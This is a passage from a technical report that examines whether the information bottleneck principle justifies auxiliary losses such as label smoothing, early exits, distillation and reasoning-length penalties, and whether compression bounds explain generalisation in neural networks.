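VIB and CEB penalise information about the input directly. Most of the auxiliary losses that researchers defend with the information bottleneck do something else: they soften the labels, attach extra classifiers, or make a small network imitate a large one. To see which of these the principle supports, it helps to split I(X;Z) into its label part and its superfluous part. The IB objective then becomes

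−(1 − β)·I(Z;Y) + β·I(X;Z|Y).

For β between 0 and 1, a loss term can improve this score by raising label information or by lowering superfluous information. A term that adds superfluous information can still improve the score if it adds enough label information. So the principle can support a loss that keeps more of the input, but only if the representation was missing label information.

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides training losses into a task component, which sets what information the representation must preserve, and a constraint component, which restricts the form it takes. Cross-entropy is a task whose target is the label, and the IB compression term is a constraint. An auxiliary objective can be a second task or a constraint, and the two tend to push I(X;Z) in opposite directions.

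| Auxiliary objective | What it rewards | Effect on I(X;Z) | Effect on I(Z;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression penalty, as in VIB | Representations close to a fixed distribution | Down | None at first, then down |
| Label smoothing, confidence penalty | Less certain predictions | Down at the output | Down at the output |
| Classifier on a middle layer | Predicting the label from that layer | No direct pressure | Up, or easier to read out |
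| Distillation | Agreement with a teacher network | Depends on the teacher | Usually up |
| Reconstruction | Recovering the input from Z | Up | Up or unchanged |
| Contrastive loss | Matching two altered copies of one input | Up for whatever the copies share | Up if they share the label |
| Penalty on reasoning length | Shorter chains of reasoning | Usually down | None at first, then down |

Reconstruction and contrastive losses usually need no labels, so they cannot separate information about the label from other information in the input. A contrastive loss can still discard whatever is changed by the alterations made to the input, such as the colour or cropping of a photograph.

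### Label smoothing

An ordinary classifier trains towards a target that gives the correct class a probability of 1. Label smoothing moves a share α of that probability to a uniform distribution over all K classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. A confidence penalty has a similar purpose, but it keeps the original targets and rewards the network for higher-entropy predictions.

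Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, connects the confidence penalty and label smoothing to VIB by treating the network's output as the representation. Suppose T is a label drawn at random from the network's output probabilities, and the decoder reads off T. Up to a constant, the confidence penalty is then cross-entropy plus β·KL[p(T|x) ‖ uniform], which has the same form as the VIB loss except that the logarithm and the average in the label term are in the opposite order. Reversing the two distributions in the divergence gives label smoothing.

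Kudo proves that, for every α from 0 to 1, the T which minimises the smoothed loss lies on the optimal IB curve for the training set. The proof assumes that no input appears in the training set with two different labels, that the network can give each training input any output probabilities, and that all examples share one smoothing distribution. The result does not cover hidden layers.

With ten equally common classes, T carries 3.32 bits about the input at α = 0, 2.60 bits at α = 0.1 and 0.90 bits at α = 0.5. All of this information concerns the label, so smoothing can only remove label information at the output. No smoothing is therefore optimal under the IB objective for any β below 1. Kudo's case for compressing T further relies on finite-sample bounds, as Tishby and Zaslavsky's did.

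The optimal T is also rather crude. It equals the true label with probability 1 − α and is a random label otherwise, much like the encoder from the previous section that sometimes outputs a blank. Kudo calls the blank encoder a trivial solution, but argues that label smoothing is different because it has proved useful in practice. If label smoothing does help, the benefit probably comes from changes inside the network that the theorem does not cover.

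There is some evidence of such changes. Kudo trained classifiers on photographs partly covered by handwritten digits unrelated to the label. A second classifier, which predicted the digit from the first network's last hidden layer, did significantly worse when the first network had been trained with label smoothing. Accuracy on the photographs did not clearly improve, but Kudo suggests that training settings chosen for the unsmoothed network may have hidden a gain. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) had earlier estimated the mutual information between 600 training images from two classes and the difference between the network's scores for those classes. The estimate rose quickly during training and then slowly fell, especially with label smoothing.

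The assumption about labels also matters. On CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 images that several people labelled, Kudo optimised the IB objective directly and found better solutions than label smoothing can reach, probably because uniform smoothing treats all wrong answers alike, whereas people confuse some classes far more often than others. Kudo also acknowledges that a network could in principle compress its output while keeping redundant information in its inner layers.

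### Classifiers on middle layers

Engineers sometimes attach small classifiers, called early exits, to the middle layers of a network and train it on

L = L_final + Σ αᵢ·Lᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the prediction loss of the classifier at layer i. The Inception image network had two of them, about a third and two thirds of the way through, each with a weight of 0.3. Its designers discarded them after training. Other networks keep their early exits and use them to answer easy cases without running the remaining layers.

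*Why should we add early exits to neural networks?* (Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues, 2020) links early exits to IB because the principle applies to every layer, so each layer could have its own IB loss. The paper describes a proposal to train layers one at a time on an approximation of that loss. But the usual exit loss is cross-entropy, which corresponds to the label half of the IB objective and has no compression term.

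The data processing inequality implies that the middle layers of a feedforward network that classifies well already hold the label information. An early exit can make that information easier to read, but the principle's label term measures only mutual information, which doesn't depend on how easy the information is to read.

Scardapane and colleagues also justify early exits without relying on IB. The extra losses can reduce overfitting, and they send gradients directly to the early layers, where the signal from the final loss may be weak. A later survey, *Split Computing and Early Exiting for Deep Learning Applications* (2021), mentions IB as a possible justification but calls a strong connection "still elusive".

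### Distillation

In distillation, a student network trains to match the outputs or internal values of a teacher network, which is usually larger. According to *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026), minimising the usual distillation loss maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two networks' predictions. But the bound can rise even when the student has nothing more to learn from the teacher's predictions. For example, if the teacher is given blends of two images and was not trained on such blends, its predictions become more uncertain and the bound rises.

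Whether distillation compresses the student depends on what information the teacher has kept. *Relational Representation Distillation* (2024) describes its version as a bottleneck because it limits the information that passes from teacher to student. *Quantifying Knowledge Distillation Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) criticises methods that align the two networks without considering the task, because the teacher may also carry information irrelevant to it.

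*Efficient Knowledge Distillation from Model Checkpoints* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites IB as a reason to keep more information about the input. It compares fully trained teachers with copies saved halfway through training. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset, one teacher scored 63.0% halfway through and 76.5% at the end. Yet one of its students reached 69.0% when taught by the half-trained copy and 68.0% when taught by the finished teacher. In the three other CIFAR-100 pairings, the half-trained teacher's advantage was between 0.01 and 0.16 points.

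Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a finished teacher has discarded too much information about the input. For example, a photograph labeled "car" may also show a person, and a half-trained network still represents that person. The student already gets the correct labels, so it needs the teacher for this other information. Wang and colleagues estimated I(X;Z) by training a decoder to reconstruct the image. By this measure, finished teachers made their students compress more, while half-trained teachers slowed the compression or reversed it. They therefore recommend using the saved copy of the teacher with the highest sum of I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y). This criterion rewards information about the input, which the IB objective penalizes.

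The derivation is weak where Wang and colleagues replace the information that teacher and student share with the difference between the amounts that each holds. Two networks can each hold one bit about the input and share nothing, if one keeps the first bit and the other keeps the second. The selection rule also adds little in practice. Students of teachers chosen this way averaged 70.9%, compared with 70.8% for students of teachers saved 70% of the way through training and 70.5% for students of the finished teachers.

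### A distillation loss meant to restore information

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning 1-Bit LiDAR-based Localization with Auxiliary Objective*, use IB to justify an auxiliary loss for BiLoc, a system that estimates a vehicle's position and orientation from laser scans. BiLoc stores most weights and activations as single bits to save memory and computation, but they argue that this leaves I(X;Z) very low and discards information that the task needs.

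Their remedy is to distil from a full-precision teacher, whose features Z* they treat as an approximation to the optimal sufficient representation. They start from the IB objective and add a reward for information shared with Z*. The loss that they actually train on is

L = L_localisation + λ₁·‖m⊙Z − Z*‖₁ + λ₂·L_structure.

The middle term pulls the student's features towards the teacher's, with a mask m that depends on how far apart the two are in each channel. L_structure is the penalty for matching a batch of student features to a batch of teacher features, with a lower penalty for scans from similar positions.

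None of the three terms penalises I(X;Z), so any compression has to come from the one-bit format or from the teacher. In their final formula, Yin and colleagues equate the localisation loss with the whole IB expression, including compression, but earlier in the paper they equate it with only the part about labels.

The auxiliary loss did help. On the Oxford dataset of city drives, the average position error was 7.56 metres, down from 8.41 metres for an earlier one-bit network of the same size. On NCLT, recorded on a university campus, it fell from 3.56 to 3.14 metres. When Yin and colleagues varied the weights on one Oxford drive, the result was worst with both λ₁ and λ₂ set to zero and best with λ₁ at 0.80 and λ₂ at 0.05.

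This ablation shows that distillation is useful here, but it doesn't show why. Yin and colleagues offer a second explanation. One-bit networks train on approximate gradients, whose errors build up as they pass back through the layers, and a loss attached directly to the encoder avoids the errors from the later part of the network. Their information measurements compare a full-precision network with an ordinary one-bit network, so they don't show whether the auxiliary loss raised I(X;Z). The principle could still justify BiLoc's loss as a way to recover label information. The full-precision version has an error of only 3.53 metres on Oxford, so the one-bit network lacks something the task needs.

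### Penalties on reasoning length

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. One can apply IB here by taking X as the prompt, Z as the reasoning and Y as the correct answer. The reasoning should then help with the answer and carry little else from the prompt.

Lei, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck*, start from the standard objective. Since I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X), and they assume that H(Z) stays constant, reducing I(X;Z) means making the reasoning more random for a given prompt. After further approximations, they train the model to maximise

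Σ Aₜ·Hₜ,

where Hₜ is the entropy of the model's choice at token t, and the advantage Aₜ estimates how much better the chosen token is than the alternatives. The term encourages randomness at tokens with a positive advantage and discourages it at those with a negative one. Nothing in it counts tokens.

With this term, a model of 7 billion parameters improved its average on three sets of competition mathematics problems from 31.5 to 33.7 under one reinforcement-learning algorithm (PPO) and from 40.6 to 42.7 under another (DAPO). The responses became shorter with PPO and longer with DAPO. An ordinary entropy bonus, which is all that remains of the compression term under their assumption, lowered the averages to 29.5 and 38.1. The gain thus depended on weighting the entropy by the advantage. Deng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *I2B-LPO*, use a similar score to filter out wordy reasoning. Their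 7-billion-parameter model still wrote 1,080 tokens per answer on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 661 after standard training, although it was also far more accurate. (Their method also branches the reasoning into alternative paths, so the score may not be responsible for either change.)

Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, derive a penalty on length itself. They argue that the standard objective doesn't fit a transformer, the usual architecture for language models. IB treats Z as the only route by which information about the input reaches the decoder. In a transformer, the part of the model that writes the answer can look back at the prompt as well as the reasoning. An objective that rewards I(Z;Y) would pay the model for repeating useful facts from the prompt, even though it can already read them there. They therefore condition on the prompt (the query)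 and maximise

I(Z;Y|X) − β·I(X;Z).

Strictly speaking, the conditional term is always zero, because the model produces its reasoning from the prompt and random draws, so the reasoning cannot contain information about the correct answer that the prompt lacks. The reasoning adds computation. For example, the prompt "37 × 48" already determines the answer 1,776, but a model may need to write some steps to find it. Massoli and colleagues replace the term with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward measures what the model can work out from the prompt and the reasoning, and is closer to the usable information of Dubois and colleagues than to mutual information.

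The compression term uses the same kind of bound as VIB, with a frozen language model Q as the fixed distribution. Each token adds −log Q(token | earlier tokens of the reasoning) to the penalty. If Q is uniform over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, every token adds 16.6 bits, so the penalty is proportional to length. With a real language model, a token with probability one half adds 1 bit and a token with probability one in a thousand adds about 10.

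A plain length penalty can greatly reduce accuracy. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) reports that one cut a small model's responses to school mathematics problems from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens, while accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. Massoli and colleagues had better results with their language-model penalty. At a mild setting, it shortened one 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning from 6,747 to 5,101 tokens on average across five mathematics benchmarks, while accuracy rose from 44.8% to 46.3%.

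At similar lengths, the language-model penalty gave higher accuracy than the uniform penalty. For the same model, it gave 49.9% at 5,113 tokens, compared with 46.0% at 5,224 for the uniform penalty. On a second model the advantage was 1.6 points. Phrases that signal redundancy appeared 7.5 times per thousand tokens in the first model, compared with 12.2 in its most accurate uniform-penalty version. The formula alone doesn't explain this, because it penalizes predictable filler less per token than a surprising step in the argument, so the reward for correct answers must be preserving the steps that matter.

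### Four predictions

VIB lowers I(X;Z), Wang and colleagues choose teachers that keep it high, and Yin and colleagues add a loss to restore it. All of them cite the information bottleneck and report better results. Since researchers can cite the principle to justify either lowering I(X;Z) or keeping it high, better accuracy alone does not support it. A test needs predictions that could turn out false. The four predictions below are this report's own reading of what the principle implies when someone claims that an auxiliary loss helps by compressing the representation. In them, "benefit" means better performance on new data.

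1. The loss should reduce superfluous information, I(X;Z|Y), compared with the same network trained without it. A fall in I(X;Z) is not enough, because the lost bits might concern the label, as they do at the output under label smoothing. Tishby and Zaslavsky describe the goal as the simplest mapping of the input that captures I(X;Y), and a mapping that loses label information does not meet that description. If I(X;Z|Y) stays the same or rises and the network still improves, something other than compression is responsible.

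2. The benefit should grow with the amount of superfluous information removed, until the network begins to lose label information. The objective follows this pattern in the three-bit example, where it improves as the two useless bits disappear and gets worse if the encoder then blurs the remaining one. Massoli and colleagues found a comparable pattern on one benchmark, where accuracy held up under moderate penalties and dropped beyond a certain point. However, they measured tokens, which are only a rough guide to information. Kudo's covered photographs fit less well, since the network lost information about the digits without a clear gain in accuracy.

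3. Removing the same amount by other means should help as much. The IB objective depends on the representation only through I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y), so it gives the same score to a noisy layer, a narrow layer and a penalised layer if these two numbers match. This prediction is the best way to separate compression from its side effects, such as those of the noise in VIB. It is also the hardest to test, because an experimenter has to match both quantities across methods. The comparison by Massoli and colleagues comes close in form, and the two penalties did not perform equally well, but reasoning of equal length can contain different amounts of information.

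4. A loss that only adds information about the input should not help. If I(Z;Y) stays fixed, each extra bit makes the objective worse by β. BiLoc is not a clear exception, because its one-bit network was probably missing label information, which the teacher could supply. A better test would add a reconstruction loss to a network whose representation is already sufficient, and check that label information did not increase. The half-trained teachers are closer to a counterexample, since Wang and colleagues attribute their advantage to information about things in the image other than the labelled object. Whether that information is really superfluous depends on whether it helps the student to label new images.

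## Does theory show that compression improves generalisation?

The four predictions depend on the assumption that a network does better on new data if its representation holds less superfluous information. Tishby and Zaslavsky inferred this from finite-sample bounds, and several groups have since tried to prove it. These groups study the generalisation gap, which is the expected loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. A network that fits its training data and has a small gap also does well on new data.

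A typical generalisation bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of n training examples. In the simplest case, training picks one function from a list of N that was chosen without using the training data. A counting argument then shows that the generalisation gap is at most about √(ln N / (2n)). The bound grows with N because a longer list gives more chances for some function to look good on the sample by luck. It is an upper limit, so a large value does not show that the gap is large. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, a bound above 1 rules nothing out, and theorists call it vacuous.

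### Early bounds

Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010) proved the bounds that Tishby and Zaslavsky's argument relies on. As *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* points out, these bounds concern the gap between the true mutual information and its estimate from a sample, rather than the generalisation gap. They do not involve a classifier's loss, so they do not show that a network with a complex representation will misclassify new images.

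Vera, Piantanida and Rey Vega (2018), in *The Role of Information Complexity and Randomization in Representation Learning*, came closer by bounding the generalisation gap in cross-entropy loss. Part of their bound grows with the square root of I(X;Z) and shrinks roughly as log(n)/√n, where n is the number of training examples. But the bound applies only if the input and the representation each have a finite number of possible values, and another part of it grows with |Z|, the number of values the representation can take. Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, write that this part dominates in reasonable setups and makes the bound vacuous. For example, a representation made of twenty binary units can take about a million values, so with 50,000 training examples |Z|/√n is about 4,700, before any constants.

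According to *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, the bound also requires far more than |X|² examples, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, |X|² is about 10⁴⁷².

Vera and colleagues acknowledged that their bound may not be the tightest, and said they meant it to show which quantities matter. They also ran experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their estimate of I(X;Z) followed the generalisation gap as they varied the noise in the representation, and it changed when they replaced true training labels with random ones.

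### The exponential conjecture

Shwartz-Ziv, Painsky and Tishby proposed a more attractive formula in 2019, in which neither |X| nor |Z| appears:

gap ≤ √((2^I(X;Z) + log(2/δ)) / 2n).

The reasoning behind the bound also relies on counting. *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* (Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah, 2019) traces it to Tishby. A representation with I(X;Z) bits has, loosely, 2^I(X;Z) distinguishable values. If there are two labels, a decoder assigns one label to each value, so the number of possible decoders is 2 raised to the number of values. Its logarithm is proportional to 2^I(X;Z), which is the term in the formula. Removing one bit from the representation would therefore tighten the bound about as much as doubling the training set.

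With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a representation that held only the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten classes would have a gap of at most 0.012. At 10 bits the limit would be 0.10. At 20 bits it would be

√(2²⁰ / 100,000) ≈ 3.2,

which gives no information about a loss between 0 and 1. The formula becomes vacuous at about 16.6 bits. VIB's best settings on MNIST, at roughly 10 to 100 bits, fall mostly on the wrong side of that line.

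Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues found two problems with the conjecture, one of which remains even if the encoder is fixed in advance. For inputs with entropy H(X) and a binary label, they prove that about 2^(6H(X)/ε)/ε² examples are enough to keep the gap to at most ε. The exponent in this bound contains a factor of 1/ε that is missing from the conjecture. They also show that this factor cannot be removed, because some distributions require at least 2^((H(X)−1)/ε) examples. With an entropy of 2 bits and a target gap of 0.01, that is 2¹⁰⁰ examples.

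Their example explains why. Suppose that one input turns up 99% of the time, and that the other 1% is spread evenly over a huge number of rare inputs. The entropy can be as low as 1 bit even if there are more than 10²⁷ rare inputs, since entropy is an average and the common input dominates it. Without any assumption about how labels relate to one another, a learner has to see a rare input to know its label. To get the error below half a percent, it must see half of them. A few bits of entropy therefore do not mean that there are only a few cases to learn. (Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues add that a loose bound can still be useful for comparing two problems that differ only in entropy.)

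### An encoder that memorises

The more serious problem for the information bottleneck is that the counting argument assumes the encoder does not depend on the training data. In a deep network, the same data trains both the encoder and the decoder. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues constructed an encoder that memorises how inputs map to labels on the training set yet looks compressed.

A simple version has two equally common classes and 50,000 training images. The encoder stores the training set. It outputs the label, 0 or 1, for any image in that set and 0 for every other image. The decoder uses this bit as its prediction. The training error is zero, but on new images the network always predicts 0 and is wrong half the time, so the generalisation gap is 0.5. Since Z is one bit, I(X;Z) is at most 1 bit, and the conjectured limit on the gap is below 0.01.

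A compression penalty would not prevent this solution. On the training set, Z equals the label, so it contains all the label information and no other information about the input. Kolchinsky and colleagues proved that this representation is optimal when the input determines the label. The IB objective, computed from the training data, gives this encoder the same score as one that has learned to recognise the classes.

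Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues conclude that low information in the features cannot guarantee generalisation unless something also restricts the encoder. Real training does restrict it, because gradient descent on a convolutional network doesn't normally produce a lookup table. But then at least part of the generalisation comes from that restriction, which I(X;Z) does not measure.

### Adding a term for the encoder

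*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, by Kawaguchi and colleagues, offers two theorems that deal with these cases separately. If the encoder is fixed independently of the training data, then, leaving out constants and smaller terms, the gap is at most of the order of

√(I(X;Z|Y) / n).

The dependence on information is no longer exponential. For 20 superfluous bits and 50,000 examples, the expression is about 0.017 (after converting bits to nats), compared with 3.2 under the conjecture. The bound contains only the superfluous information, so it matches CEB's penalty better than VIB's.

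The proof separates representations that occur with typical probabilities from the rest. The atypical ones are rare enough to add only a term of order 1/√n. There are about 2^I(X;Z|Y) typical ones per class, and the proof compares the frequency of each in the training set with its true probability. A recent result on such frequencies lets the error grow with the logarithm of the number of typical representations instead of the number itself, which removes the exponential dependence on I(X;Z|Y).

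For an encoder φ that learns from the training set S, the bound becomes

√((I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) / n).

The added term measures how much information the trained encoder contains about its training data. It is zero if every training set produces the same encoder. The memorising encoder has to store at least one bit for each of its 50,000 labels, which raises the expression to 0.83, so the bound no longer contradicts a gap of 0.5.

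The bound holds at every layer, so the layer with the lowest value gives the tightest bound. In early layers, few trained weights lie between the input and the representation Z, so the encoder term is small, but Z still holds most of the information in the input. Later layers hold less of that information but depend more on the training data. Kawaguchi and colleagues present this as the first rigorous generalisation bound for the information bottleneck with a learned encoder. They also write that controlling the information "is not the only or necessary way" to control generalisation errors, whereas Tishby and Zaslavsky had called compression necessary.

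### How well the terms predict the gap

Kawaguchi and colleagues then checked whether estimates of these quantities predict the gap. They first trained 216 small networks to sort points in the plane into five classes, with 50 training points each, and held an estimate of I(X;Z) fixed at about half its unconstrained level. They kept the 180 networks that fitted the training data reasonably well. To estimate the encoder term, they used a method called SWAG, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights that training passes through, and compared these distributions across training sets.

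The Pearson correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.38 for the representation term, I(X;Z|Y), and 0.02 for the encoder term. Their sum had a correlation of 0.41 when the encoder term was rescaled to the same average size as the representation term, but only 0.02 without rescaling. The theorem adds the two terms without rescaling them, so this experiment gives the sum little support.

The larger experiment used 540 residual networks, a standard image architecture, trained without a compression penalty on samples of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks differed in architecture, weight decay, batch size, training sample and random seed. The networks contain no noise, so Kawaguchi and colleagues added some to the representations for the measurement only. The table gives the correlations with the gap in loss. Spearman's coefficient compares only how the networks rank.

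| Estimated quantity | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z), average over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| I(X;Z), lowest layer | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| I(X;Z∣Y), average over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| I(X;Z∣Y), lowest layer | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| I(whole network; S) | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| I(X;Z∣Y) + I(φ;S), lowest layer | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The sum did best, as the theorem suggests. However, the plain average of I(X;Z) ranked the networks almost as well, and subtracting the label information made practically no difference. The experiment also doesn't show that lowering I(X;Z) would have reduced the generalisation gap, since something else, such as weight decay, could affect both.

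In a further experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues again trained 216 small networks, this time adding the compression penalty proposed by Kirsch and colleagues. I(X;Z) and I(X;Z|Y) then predicted the generalisation gap less well than before. A quantity that tracks the gap in ordinary networks may therefore stop tracking it once training optimises it directly through a loss term.

### Objections to the bound

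Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski give four reasons not to use I(X;Z) as a penalty. The first two are Amjad and Geiger's objections about infinite values and invertible changes. The third is that experiments have linked the generalisation gap to how tightly representations cluster in space rather than to I(X;Z). The fourth is that they find the published bounds unconvincing, including the one by Kawaguchi and colleagues. They raise three concerns that they could not resolve.

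- The encoder term may grow with the training set. A rate of 1/√n needs I(φ;S) to stay roughly constant as n increases, but both S and the trained encoder change with n.
- The constants contain entropies. When Sefidgaran and colleagues collect the terms, I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S) turns into H(Z|Y) + H(φ), which is larger for noisy encoders.
- Another factor is a sum whose number of terms can grow like 2^H(Z|Y). It stays small only if the terms shrink quickly enough, which may not always be the case. Otherwise the exponential is back.

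The concern about entropies matters most for VIB because VIB compresses by adding noise, which does not improve the bound. Suppose the encoder in the three-bit example replaces the two useless bits with coin flips. I(X;Z|Y) falls from 2 to 0, but H(Z|Y) remains at 2, so the bound is no better than for a full copy of the input. Kawaguchi and colleagues had already mentioned the extra entropy term and said that it is zero for networks without noise at test time, which is the usual case, and small when the noise is small.

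The input with many rare values supports the worry about a hidden exponential. Its entropy is 1 bit, so at 10²⁰ examples the main expression for a fixed encoder is about 10⁻¹⁰. Yet a decoder that memorises every rare value in the training set and guesses on the other rare values still has a gap of about half a percentage point, because the training set contains almost none of the 10²⁷. The constants must therefore be enormous for this distribution. The theorem describes what happens as n grows without limit, so it can't be used to estimate the gap for a real dataset.

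### Describing all the representations together

Sefidgaran and colleagues propose a different measure of complexity, based on minimum description length (MDL), the idea that a good model allows a short description of the data. Their measure is the number of bits needed to describe the representations of a whole dataset together, whereas mutual information counts the bits in each example's representation separately. Describing the representations together can take far fewer bits if a simple rule produced them.

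One of their examples is a classifier that predicts 1 whenever a number between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold. If the classes are balanced, each prediction carries one bit about its input, however much data there is. A bound based on mutual information adds up these bits, so it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. But a threshold can label 100,000 inputs in only 100,001 ways, because the labels depend only on where the threshold falls among the sorted inputs. Describing all 100,000 predictions therefore takes 16.6 bits. If half the inputs are training examples and half are new, the corresponding bound on the average generalisation gap is about 0.02. The same count applies if the classifier reads a representation that is a full copy of its input, so a small gap doesn't require compressing the input.

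For an encoder and decoder, they imagine a second sample of n new examples alongside the training set. They measure the divergence between the encoder's distribution of all 2n representations and a reference distribution Q. Q may depend on the inputs, the labels and the encoder, but it must not change when two examples with the same label swap representations. Calling the average divergence MDL(Q), and with K classes, the expected gap is at most

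2·√((2·MDL(Q) + K + 2) / n).

They can also apply the formula to a slightly blurred version of the encoder and add the error from the blurring, which keeps the bound finite for noise-free networks.

This measure detects the memorising encoder without a separate encoder term. Among examples labelled 1, the encoder outputs 1 for those in the training set and 0 for the new ones. Q has to treat the two groups alike, so describing which examples get an output of 1 takes nearly 50,000 bits, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

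### A penalty derived from description length

VIB's penalty corresponds to the simplest choice of Q, a fixed standard Gaussian for every example. Sefidgaran and colleagues replaced it with several Gaussians per class, whose means and variances adapt to the representations during training. They call this category-dependent VIB (CDVIB). It resembles CEB, which learns a distribution for each label. With a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, CDVIB did about 2.5% better than VIB, averaged over five runs.

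*Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* (Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, 2025), from the same group, tightens the bound. If the training error is zero, the bound on the gap is approximately of order MDL(Q)/n rather than its square root. For instance, when MDL(Q)/n is 0.02, its square root is 0.14. The paper also changes the penalty so that a weighted mixture of Gaussians describes each class. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs, at the best setting found for each penalty.

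| Encoder and dataset | No penalty | VIB | CDVIB | Gaussian mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 61.2 | 62.6 | 64.9 | 68.1 |
| Small network, USPS digits | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 | 96.3 |
| Small network, INTEL | 75.6 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 77.6 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 83.5 | 84.8 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 45.4 | 45.8 | 46.3 | 49.7 |

VIB gained 0.3 to 1.4 points over no penalty, and the Gaussian mixture gained 1.5 to 6.9. The methods rank in the same order in every row, which is good evidence that the choice of reference distribution matters, but weaker evidence for the theory behind the choice. The bound involves both training examples and new ones, but new examples are not available during training, so the penalty covers only the training half. On that half, the memorising encoder's outputs match the labels perfectly, and a class-dependent penalty can fall to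 zero. The loss therefore lacks the part of MDL(Q) that detects memorisation. Sefidgaran and colleagues say that updating the Gaussians slowly partly makes up for this.

Other theorists have moved away from mutual information. *Conjugate Learning Theory* notes that it is hard to estimate in high dimensions, and bounds the generalisation gap using the information lost in irreversible operations, the largest possible loss and a generalised conditional entropy.

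### Description length of the weights

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, connect description length to the encoder term of Kawaguchi and colleagues. If θ stands for the encoder's weights, stored at finite precision, and L(θ) for the length of a code that describes them, then

I(φ;S) ≤ H(φ) ≤ H(θ) ≤ E[L(θ)].

The mutual information between the encoder and the training set is at most the encoder's entropy. The weights determine the encoder, so its entropy is at most the entropy of the weights, which is in turn at most the average length of any lossless code for them. A network whose weights have a short description therefore also has a small encoder term.

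Such a description is hard to find. Ten million weights at 32 bits each take 320 million bits if stored directly, and with 50,000 examples this puts the expression from Kawaguchi and colleagues at about 67. Yang and colleagues avoid writing a code for the weights. They divide the training set into 40 blocks of increasing size and train the network on a growing number of them. At each stage they record the cross-entropy on the next block before training on it, with the first block scored as pure guessing. The prequential regret is the sum of these losses minus the final network's loss on the same labels.

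Someone who has the inputs and the training program could receive the labels block by block, repeat the training, and end up with the finished network. The message must therefore contain the network as well as the labels, and the regret is the length of the message minus the number of bits needed to encode the labels. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, measured against the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces. The proof requires a condition that they cannot check directly. The condition fails if the network underfits or if it memorises so strongly that its weights almost identify the training labels.

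On CIFAR-10 they trained 540 networks with the same range of settings as Kawaguchi and colleagues. The regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap in both loss and classification error. The best sum of information terms had reached 0.85 for loss and 0.76 for classification error. On CIFAR-100, with 99 networks, they report correlations of 0.9 or higher. Three badly underfitted networks had a negative regret, which cannot be a description length because description lengths are never negative.

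These correlations involve the regret, not the encoder term, which Yang and colleagues did not estimate. The regret is also similar to an ordinary test, because each block is new data for the network that predicts it. It therefore compares losses on unseen examples with the final loss on the training set, and a network that generalises poorly will usually score badly on it, whatever the reason. The result can help predict the gap without a separate test set, but it is not independent evidence that compression causes generalisation.

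Their formal guarantee is weaker still. It covers a random split of m + n examples into m for training and n for testing, and its description of the network includes which examples went where. Suppose a network gets every training label right and every test label wrong. The probability that a random split separates the examples this way is one divided by the number of possible splits. The bound excludes only outcomes less likely than δ/2 times that probability, so it allows this one. The connection between regret and description length can still hold, but this theorem does not turn it into a limit on the test error.

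### What this means for a penalty on I(X;Z)

The only theorem here in which low information about the input is enough for generalisation requires an encoder that does not depend on the training data. A compression penalty, however, works by training the encoder. The theorem can still apply if one dataset trains the encoder with the penalty and another trains the decoder, as in some forms of transfer learning. Usually both parts learn from the same labelled examples. The bound then includes I(φ;S), and a penalty on I(X;Z) or I(X;Z|Y) alone does not stop that term from rising, with the memorising encoder as the extreme case.

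An experimenter who finds that a penalty lowered the superfluous information therefore also needs to know whether the encoder came to depend more on its training set. An auxiliary loss that keeps more of the input could still reduce the generalisation gap if it makes the encoder depend less on the labelled examples, for instance by training it on other data. Kawaguchi and colleagues expect transfer learning to lower the encoder term in this way.

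## Do ordinary networks compress their inputs as they learn?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that ordinary training already compresses the layers. If it does, the case for a compression penalty is weaker. Researchers have disputed the finding ever since, and much of the dispute is about what the estimates of I(X;Z) measure.

### The 2017 experiment

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby chose a task with few enough inputs to enumerate. Each input is a string of 12 bits. The 4,096 possible inputs are equally likely, and each belongs to one of two classes. The network has fully connected layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units. Each hidden unit sums its weighted inputs and passes the result through tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1.

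To measure information, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into. Z then has a finite number of values, so they could calculate I(X;Z) by counting how many of the 4,096 inputs produced each value. They repeated the measurement throughout training for 50 networks with different random starting weights and plotted the averages on the information plane.

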